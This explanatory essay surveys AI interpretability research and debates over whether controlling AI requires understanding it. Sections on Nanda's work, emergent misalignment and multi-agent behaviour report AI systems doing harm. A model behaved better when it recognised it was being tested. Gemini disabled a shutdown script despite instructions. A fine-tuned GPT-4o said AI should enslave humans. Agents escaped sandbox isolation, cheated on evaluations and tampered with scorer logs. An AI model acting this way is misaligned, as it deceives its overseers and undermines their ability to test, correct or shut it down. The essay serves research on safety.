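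Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. If a company has three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. That gives 99.9% reliability, which Nanda tentatively suggests as a high standard. But if one dangerous action in a hundred is disguised well enough to get past every safeguard, adding similar layers cannot raise reliability above 99%. An extra layer is therefore most useful if it fails on different cases from the others. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, may fail on different cases because they do not rely on what the model writes. They also use little enough computation to run all the time and pass suspicious cases on to a slower check.

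He does not claim that such a portfolio would be enough for an AI system far more intelligent than people. He doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards for such a system, though he is unsure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He thinks people may end up neither understanding nor controlling the most capable systems. His case for layered safeguards mainly concerns the powerful but less extreme systems that would come first, so it counts more against the hope that interpretability will deliver control than against the claim that control requires understanding.

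### Judging methods by results

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, partly because of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for work that researchers can check on today's models. The team now starts from a safety goal and chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem on an existing model that should become easier if the team makes progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail.

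The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than sparse autoencoders. Their understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to repair the test.

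This supports the view that partial understanding can be useful, but it is weaker evidence for control, because the researchers had improved a measurement and nobody could be sure that they had removed all of the model's awareness of being tested. Several other steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not bring out the bad behaviour. A model's statements about being tested may therefore be a poor measure of how much the test affects it. Conversely, a steering vector might cause bad behaviour as a side effect, and the team calls ruling this out a core difficulty.

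In another example, the team explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that asking for the next one would lead to its being shut down before it had finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and it sometimes did, even when told to let the shutdown happen. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, suggested that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence over the problems, the model complied every time. This confirmed a prediction of their explanation, so they did not have to rely on the written reasoning alone.

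The team no longer thinks that methods which look inside a network are inherently more rigorous. It also acknowledges that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of them but fail on a model that was deceiving people strategically. Success on a proxy task, like any result from a sample of conditions, may not hold outside that sample.

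One critic objected that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* would steer people away from the most important discoveries, because nobody can say in advance how a breakthrough will be useful. Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics, especially before he invented it. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not want everyone to abandon it. Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six orientations in the field.

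### Complex systems and short explanations

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in their AI Frontiers article of May 2025, arguing that trying to reduce networks to mechanisms is probably mistaken in principle. Like Hopfield, they point out that nobody studies the weather molecule by molecule, and they add that few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. They class large AI models with these complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections.

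Their main argument is that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation that a person can hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. If that much compression were possible, they suggest, the model need not have been so large in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark from 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

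Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with a list of methods that disappointed researchers. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a network's decision, but some hardly changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the units behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but those units did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from interpretability over the previous decade as "roughly nonexistent".

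The argument about length counts against a complete account that a person could hold in mind, but it doesn't rule out short answers to particular questions, because these don't describe the whole system. The pressure of a gas is a single number, but this doesn't imply that the gas could have had fewer molecules. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know whether a model recognises tests doesn't need an explanation of how it writes poetry.

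Hendrycks and Hiscott also support studying networks' insides. They object to building up from units and circuits, and recommend representation engineering, the whole-layer approach that Hendrycks helped develop. The vector that revealed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour a few months later was of this general kind, which supports their recommendation. But their point about unusual cases also applies to representation engineering, because a single direction in a layer is an even more compressed description than a circuit and can just as easily leave out a rare mechanism.

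The sceptics may also be too pessimistic about how much structure people can recognise. The newsletter Hyperdimensional reports that Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, recently claimed that networks may be far easier to understand than he and others had thought. He looked again at a unit in an image network that seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars, and concluded that it detects V shapes. He argues that researchers had been looking for human categories and missing the network's own. The newsletter warns that he may be wrong, or wrong about what his discovery means. If he is right, though, the wait for understanding would be shorter than the sceptics assume.

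### Steam engines and boilers

Amodei called people's ignorance of their own AI systems essentially unprecedented. Hyperdimensional offers the steam engine as a precedent, because for a long time people knew only that it worked. Thomas Newcomen's engine pumped water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and physicists did not settle the basic laws of thermodynamics until around 1850. By then steam engines were driving factories, ships and railways.

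What engineers lacked was a theory of heat. To prevent an explosion, they mostly needed to know about pressure and the strength of metal, and they could measure both. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is

stress = pressure × radius / wall thickness

A pressure of 0.5 megapascals (about five atmospheres) in a boiler with a radius of half a metre and a wall one centimetre thick produces a stress of 25 megapascals in the wall. Good wrought iron breaks at roughly 300, so sound plates would have a wide margin, though riveted seams were weaker. A safety valve limited the pressure. A weight held the valve shut until the steam pushed hard enough to lift it and escape. The valve worked however the fire behaved, and the engineer did not need to know what heat was.

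Engineers could also test a boiler by filling it with cold water at well above its working pressure. If it held, it would hold at every lower pressure too, as long as it stayed in the same condition, so one test covered a range of pressures that nobody had tried. Boiler explosions still killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century. Plates corroded, operators let the water run low, and some tied down the safety valves. Regular inspection and construction standards came largely in response to these disasters.

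The history refutes the broad principle that people cannot control what they cannot explain, but it is a poor guide to language models because nobody has found a quantity that can be limited to keep them safe, as pressure can for a boiler. A model may pass a harder test and fail an easier one, for example by refusing a thousand cleverly disguised harmful requests and then agreeing to a plainly worded one. Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently in tests, whereas a boiler behaves the same when an inspector is present. A burst boiler is obvious and affects one place, while a flaw in a model is present in every copy and may go unnoticed. The closest AI equivalent of a safety valve is probably a limit outside the model, such as a program that blocks certain actions whatever the reason for them.

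### Must a good regulator be a model?

A theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, seems to support the opposite view. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that regulating a system requires making a model of it. People would then seem to need a model of AI to regulate it, which sounds much like needing to understand it.

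The proof has narrower conditions than the title. It covers only a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple". Success means that the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each outcome, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a room is cold, mild or hot equally often. If a regulator does nothing, the three outcomes remain equally likely and H is about 1.58. If it heats the room when it is cold, cools it when it is hot and otherwise leaves it alone, the room always ends up mild and H is zero. H would also be zero for a regulator that always produced a freezing room, because entropy measures only how much the outcome varies, not whether it is desirable.

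The proof then takes two steps:

1. Suppose the regulator responds to the same state in different ways that lead to different outcomes. Using the response with the more common outcome more often would lower the entropy. The most successful regulator therefore produces only one outcome from each state.
2. Suppose two responses to a state lead to the same outcome, as a fan and an air conditioner might in the hot room. Choosing between them at random does no harm but is needlessly complicated, so the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

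The best and simplest regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state of the system. In the theorem, "model" means only this correspondence. The original proof also assumes that the state and the response completely determine the outcome. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes this assumption.

A thermostat with a three-way switch meets this definition, although nobody would normally say it contains a model of the room. John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, makes this complaint in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. People who build a model usually reconstruct the values of a system's variables, but a regulator can satisfy the theorem without doing so. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, people still debate whether the 1970 paper shows what it claims.

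Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding an information bottleneck, which requires the regulator to compress its observations into a limited memory before it receives its goal. Suppose a thermostat reads the temperature in the morning but receives its target only at noon. If the target could be anything, the thermostat has to store the temperature itself, because the right response depends on both. With a fixed target, it could store just an instruction such as "heat". When the range of possible tasks is wide enough, the best regulator with the smallest memory has to store everything its observations reveal about the system's state, including how uncertain that state is, so it contains a model in the ordinary sense.

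Even this does not require a person to understand anything, because the model is in the regulator. A company could use one network to monitor another, and the monitoring network might contain an excellent model that nobody could read. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result by a different argument in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They note that researchers have built many systems that perform tasks but apparently contain no model, and prove that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as if it had beliefs about its surroundings. On their account, the model is part of an observer's description of the agent, and the agent can regulate without an observer.

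If people are the regulator, they need to distinguish only those states of the AI system that call for different responses. For example, if the aim is to stop a program from sending data over the internet, and it runs on a computer with no connection of any kind, the right response is the same whatever the program attempts. The "model" the theorem requires is then a rule that gives the same answer for every state and contains no information about the program. People still need to know that the computer is really disconnected. Most useful AI systems can't be isolated this completely, because people have to read their output and act on it.

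The theorem also does not apply to regulators that are merely good enough, as most real ones are. Wentworth's version does give some support to Hopfield's side, because the more varied and unforeseen the tasks an overseer has to handle, the closer the overseer comes to needing a real model of the system.

### When outward signs become less reliable

Some researchers design safeguards meant to work even if nobody trusts the model, mainly by limiting what it can do. Others rely more on watching for signs of trouble, and a model's written reasoning has been among the most useful of these. In September 2026, OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less reliable for this purpose.

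A layered defence can become much weaker when a model's reasoning becomes less informative. Suppose a model attempts 100 dangerous actions. A monitor that reads its reasoning catches 90, and a probe on its activations catches 80% of the remaining ten, so two get through. If the reasoning becomes less informative and the monitor catches only 50, the same probe catches 40 of the other 50, and ten get through. Five times as many dangerous actions get past the defence, but the probe now catches 40 rather than eight. A decline in outward signs is therefore a reason to invest more in looking inside networks, even for someone who never expects to understand them fully.

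Nanda argued in 2025 that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps, so its written reasoning is likely to contain important information. But a more capable model has fewer tasks at its limit, and it may do more of the rest without writing anything revealing. If so, written reasoning will become less informative as models become more dangerous. One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* thought it reasonably likely that the models most in need of control would reason in forms people cannot read, and had designed safeguards that assumed no readable reasoning would be available.

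Limits on what a model can do are less vulnerable to this problem, because a blocked action stays blocked whatever the model writes, though people still need to know which actions to block. The problem is more serious for diagnoses such as the explanation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown. The researchers could test that explanation by changing the prompt, but they got it from the model's reasoning. If the reasoning had been less informative, they might not have known what to test.

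## Do trained networks acquire properties that nobody foresaw?

People can test for a behaviour only if they have some idea of what to look for. If trained networks seldom acquire properties that nobody expected, ordinary testing may catch most problems, but if they often do, Hopfield's worry about unwanted things hidden inside them is more justified.

A property is unforeseen if nobody predicted it before it appeared, and unforeseeable only if nobody could have predicted it with the information and methods available at the time. A surprise shows that a property was unforeseen, but not that it was unforeseeable, because a measurement that nobody thought to take might have made it possible to predict.

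### Abilities that appear with scale

Language models predict text better as developers make them larger and train them for longer. Their average prediction error, or loss, falls so smoothly that researchers can predict it for models nobody has built. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that did not follow this pattern. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores.

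On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of 57 tests in subjects such as history and law, models trained with about 10^22 arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with thirty to fifty times as many did far better.

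Experts have sometimes been wrong about what larger networks would be able to do. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had proposed, mainly because it was larger.

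A model's size is not a reliable warning sign either. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not. Better training data may explain the difference. Some techniques also work only on models above a certain size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering began to help at about 100 billion parameters, and one method of training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A developer who had tried that method only on small models would probably have dropped it.

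### How a measure can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that such jumps can come from the way researchers score the answers. Many tests give credit only for an answer that matches the correct one exactly. Suppose a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent. It then gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

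| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (−ln p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model's mistakes per answer fall from five to one, while its exact-match score rises from almost zero to more than a third.

The loss makes later scores easier to predict because it often follows a power law, which means that multiplying a model's size by a fixed factor multiplies its loss by another fixed factor. Suppose the model in the second row is ten times the size of the one in the first. Another tenfold increase should then reduce the loss from 0.105 to about 0.016, which corresponds to 85% of answers entirely right. The exact-match scores alone, 0.1% and 35%, would have provided much less basis for a prediction.

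Small tests make a jump look even sharper. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row has a 91% chance of scoring zero, which would make it seem to lack the ability altogether.

The same arithmetic applies to a well-known example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* gives scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If the answers have three digits and errors are independent, the chance of getting each digit right rose from 22% to 43% and then to 93%. It gained about 19 percentage points per doubling in size at first and about 13 afterwards, with no sign of a jump.

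Multiple-choice tests can produce the same effect. Suppose four models of increasing size assign a probability p of 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60 to the correct one of two options. Their usual grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1, because the grade depends only on which option is more probable. The squared error, (1 − p)², falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.16.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the exact-match score but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of those abilities appeared under just two measures, exact match and the multiple-choice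 grade. They then created an artificial jump in the measured performance of networks that compress and rebuild images, by counting only the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off.

Some emergent abilities of language models still appear as jumps when researchers change how they measure performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test at successive stages of training. It reports that performance began to improve only once the general loss had fallen below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer or the squared error. For such tests, the loss may be a better guide than the number of parameters, but researchers still have to find the threshold.

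The reply from measurement shows that many unforeseen jumps could have been roughly predicted with the right test and the right measure. But the jump in exact answers can matter in practice. If a cyberattack has ten steps and fails unless every step succeeds, a model that gets each step right half the time is almost harmless, but raising that rate to nine times in ten makes it dangerous. The reply also covers only tasks that already have tests, so it doesn't help to predict a behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

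### A stricter test of emergence

*Large Language Models and Emergence*, by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, argues that neither surprise nor suddenness is enough for emergence. A program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds its last control loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergent. At a minimum, the paper requires a short description in terms of a few large-scale quantities, based on what is inside the network. These quantities might result, for instance, from a reorganisation as the network grows or from a compressed internal model of its data.

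Training makes unforeseen properties harder to establish in neural networks than in physical systems. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, which nobody designed and which arises from the interactions of simple atoms. Training, however, adjusts every weight of a language model separately, using a vast amount of human text. It may therefore have put a new ability in piece by piece, and we could only find out by examining the inside of the network.

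A transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello may have acquired a property that nobody foresaw. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, although it had never received a board as input. But a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict legal moves. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell concluded in 2025 that the case for emergent abilities in language models was still incomplete.

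*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jump together in small transformers, and interprets this as a real reorganisation. Some of the measures, such as word length and vocabulary, describe text rather than the network's internal state, so they do not establish a reorganisation under the stricter test.

This test does not depend on whether anyone foresaw the property. The pressure of a gas is a textbook example of a large-scale quantity, yet engineers can predict it very well. An unforeseen behaviour, meanwhile, may have no simple internal description.

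### A sudden change with a gradual cause

The small transformer that learned clock-face addition is also the best-understood case of a network changing suddenly. Nanda and others trained it to add numbers that wrap round at 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its accuracy soon reached 100% on its training sums but stayed low on others. Much later in training, it began to get those right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

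Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm the network had learned. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

cos(ω(a + b − c))

where ω is an angle. On an ordinary clock, ω could be 30°, the angle between neighbouring hours. For 8 + 7, the right answer, 3, scores 1, because a + b − c is 12 and the angle is a full turn. The neighbouring answers, 2 and 4, score 0.87.

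With 113 numbers, neighbours are only about 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score just 0.0015 higher than they do. The network therefore adds up terms with several angles. If the clock also uses an angle of 150°, the right answer scores 2 in total, its neighbours score 0, and the best wrong answers score 1.

Once Nanda and colleagues understood this algorithm, they could measure how far it had developed at each stage of training. They found three phases. The network first memorised the training sums. A circuit for the general algorithm then grew gradually, while performance on unseen sums remained poor. Finally, training removed the memorised material. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), this material had acted as noise that drowned out the general algorithm, and performance on unseen sums jumped when the algorithm became strong enough to compete with it.

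The argument about measures does not fully explain this case, because the loss on unseen sums is a continuous measure and it also changed sharply. Only measurements inside the network showed steady progress beforehand.

Someone with the right internal measure could therefore have foreseen grokking, although nobody did. Nanda and colleagues could define that measure only after reverse-engineering a network that had already grokked. They could use it to forecast the same change in another network learning the same task, but for most of what a language model learns, nobody has identified an algorithm to track.

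### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is a clearer example of an unforeseen property, because nobody was looking for it. Betley and colleagues call it "a coincidental discovery". They had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples) to write insecure code, for a study of whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, its answer was no.

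*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) and a later journal article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describe an experiment in which GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each request was answered with code that contained a security flaw, without comment or explanation. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice in answer to harmless questions.

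On a set of questions the researchers had selected, the modified GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These rates depend on the choice of questions, so they do not measure how often the models would give harmful answers in general.

The researchers compared these models with three control groups:

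- models trained in a very similar way on secure code
- models trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching
- models trained to comply with harmful requests

None of the control groups showed similar broad misalignment. The second group is especially informative because its code was identical but it differed in whether the assistant seemed to be harming an unsuspecting user. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as its content.

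The models in the third group went along with harmful requests, whereas the models trained on insecure code generally still refused them. A developer who ran only a standard test for refusals would have thought the insecure-code models were safe.

Like the rabbit detector's training pictures, the 6,000 examples were compatible with more than one rule. They fit an assistant that writes bad code only when asked for code, but also one that tries to harm its users in general. Nobody had predicted that training would move a model so far towards the second kind.

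The effect also occurs with training data other than code. The researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued sequences of numbers, then removed this instruction and trained other models on the sequences alone. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The models trained on them also gave misaligned answers, especially when the format of a question resembled the training data. Number sequences from an ordinary or helpful GPT-4o had almost no such effect.

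Format also affected the insecure-code models. All of them gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer as a Python string, including some that had seemed unaffected before. A model may therefore pass a test only because of the test's format.

Betley and colleagues also checked whether they could stop training before the problem appeared. After about 40 training steps, an open model with 32 billion parameters began to differ from the secure-code models in its probability of making misaligned choices. The models' coding had begun to diverge earlier but was still changing afterwards, so there was no obvious time to stop when the model had fully learned the narrow task but had not begun to develop the broader problem.

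They found the effect even in a base model, which had been trained only to predict text, not to behave as a helpful assistant. The effect therefore doesn't require safety training. The exact rates for base models are less certain, because these models answered every question with code, and it was sometimes hard to tell insecure code from a misaligned answer.

### A persona inside the network

In June 2025, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for a cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that feature 10 in their dictionary was the most effective at making the original model misaligned when artificially activated. In the pretraining text, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks that try to change the model's idea of its own character.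 The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature because it seemed to represent a character with several consistent traits rather than a single trait.

Suppressing the feature in misaligned models reduced the bad answers, and fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

Training a model on insecure code can change its answers on unrelated subjects, possibly because it strengthens the model's representation of villains. Ordinary text contains many villains, and a model that learns to predict their words needs some representation of how they talk and act.

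Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this account in four models with publicly available weights. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Activating individual features in normal models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to its original level. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

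A persona feature comes close to what Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell ask for, because it is a single internal quantity that affects behaviour on many unrelated subjects and researchers can use it without following individual weights. It is only a partial description, though, because several features are involved and none determines which questions will get a bad answer.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) addressed that last problem. They recorded a model's activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and from these they could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The network therefore contained information about the coming misbehaviour before the harmful training began.

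This is the best evidence that emergent misalignment could in principle have been foreseen. But researchers have to fit such a predictor to alignment scores from models that have already been through the harmful training, so it could not have revealed the phenomenon before anyone had seen an example. Explanations have also come after the fact, since researchers identified the toxic persona only once the misbehaviour gave them a reason to look for it.

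### How general is the effect?

Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of cheating on tasks. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty raised its score on an honesty benchmark above that of the original model, but lowered the rate of misaligned answers only to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method.

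Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) got a less favourable result when they tried to replicate the effect in 12 open-weight models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that they found consistent misalignment across repeated training runs in only two, and mostly in the largest models. Stopping training early removed the effect in one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

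*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as considerably more brittle than earlier work had implied. In its experiments, differences in response length were the main reason a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. Once the researchers had made the lengths similar while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. This is a reason for caution about other quick repairs, though it does not show that OpenAI's had the same cause.

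The original finding is still surprising, but this sensitivity means it should be described with care. Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour in some models under some conditions, which researchers cannot yet specify well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. It proposes a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour in each model before and after fine-tuning, with a matched set of harmless training data as a control. This should help separate changes caused by the harmful data from faults the model already had and from a general loss of ability.

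### A trait carried by numbers

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader could at least see that the training code was insecure. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported a case, which they call subliminal learning, where the data contain no visible sign of what the model will learn.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to have a trait such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then generates unrelated output, such as continuations of number sequences like "845, 778, 982". Researchers train a second model, the student, on this output. The student sometimes acquires the trait, even though the output never explicitly mentions it. It may name the cat as its favourite animal and even begin its answer with "Purrfect!"

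Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model. The teacher and student generally had to start from the same or closely related weights. A unit with two weights shows why the starting weights might matter.

Suppose a unit's original weights are (1, 0). For the input (0, 1), which stands for a question about animals, the unit outputs 0. Giving the teacher its trait changes the weights to (1, 1), so the output for that question becomes 1. For the input (1, 0.5), which stands for a number sequence, the original unit outputs 1 and the teacher outputs 1.5.

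If gradient descent trains a student, which starts as a copy of the original, to give 1.5 on the number sequence, the weights move in proportion to that input and end at (1.4, 0.2). The student's answer to the animal question rises from 0 to 0.2, although it was not trained on that question. A student that started from the weights (2, 0) would end at (1.6, −0.2), and its answer to the animal question would move away from the teacher's. The numbers contain information about how the teacher's weights changed, but training on them moves a student's other answers toward the teacher's only if the student starts with similar weights.

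In hindsight, the effect has a simple explanation in a simple model, but people who check training data would not normally expect number sequences to convey a fondness for cats. Filtering out references to a trait cannot remove the effect if the data contains no such references.

Researchers also dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common, inexpensive fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The paper's experiments concern open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation is correct, developers might be able to avoid the effect by changing their training method, but researchers would still have learned of this side effect only after observing it.

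### Behaviour that arises among many agents

Examining one network would not reveal everything that many copies might do together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on outside investigators' six days at OpenAI, describes how about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, although they were running in separate sandboxes that should have isolated them. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), they developed a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the automatic scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs. The general risk was foreseeable, since Horvitz and West had warned a month earlier about growing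 communication among agents. But a researcher who studied a single agent's network might at most have found a tendency to cheat, because the coordination depended on messages that the agents exchanged while running.

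## Does knowing the parts add up to knowing the whole?

Neuroscientists usually cannot check whether they have explained a brain correctly. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried their field's methods on a computer chip, which engineers understand at every level. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record all of its roughly 3,500 transistors (tiny electronic switches) at every moment and remove any one, which nobody can do with the cells of a brain.

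One standard method is to damage a part and see what stops working. When Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. No transistor on the chip is specific to a game, although a neuroscientist might call these the Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that the games use in different ways. If only Donkey Kong added numbers that required carrying a digit, a transistor in the carrying circuit would look essential to that game alone.

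Another method compares a part's activity with what is on the screen. Some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest point, although they had no direct role in producing it. According to *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell biology, Jonas and Kording could not use these techniques to satisfactorily explain how the chip worked, and biologists who study how genes regulate one another are in a similar position.

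Researchers who study neural networks also have complete recordings and can change any part. The chip study shows that these advantages do not guarantee an explanation, and that good data can appear to support a false one. Jonas and Kording could recognise the false explanations because they already knew how the chip worked, but nobody has that knowledge of a language model.

Engineers understand the chip from its parts by grouping transistors into logic gates, and gates into adders and memory registers. They can then work out what the chip will do with a program it has never run. So the study does not show that a whole can't be understood from its parts. Its methods failed because they did not find this intermediate level. The chip's designers built in that level, whereas training may not have given a language model anything so orderly. But researchers can do more with a network than remove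 one part at a time, and they have fully worked out some small ones, such as the transformer that learned clock-face addition.

### What decomposition leaves out

In the companion study to *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they thought the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The researchers chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying, so this estimate is not a success rate for prompts in general.

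Sparse autoencoders also never reconstruct a layer's activations exactly. Researchers can measure the effect of this error by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction and testing how much worse the network predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits of features requires autoencoders at several layers, which can reduce performance further.

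He thought many people had missed this because of how papers report the error. Suppose every tenfold increase in training computation lowers a model's loss by a ninth, and the model has a loss of 2.0. An autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.25 has cancelled the benefit of the last tenfold increase. A common score compares this rise with the damage from replacing the layer's activations with zeros. If that would raise the loss by 8, to 10, the autoencoder has avoided 7.75 of the 8 and scores 97%. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, agreed in a reply that this comparison gives misleadingly large numbers. Bushnaq's estimate applies to the autoencoders of 2024, but the two ways of scoring differ for any autoencoder.

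Features can be less clear than their labels suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different features from the same model. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

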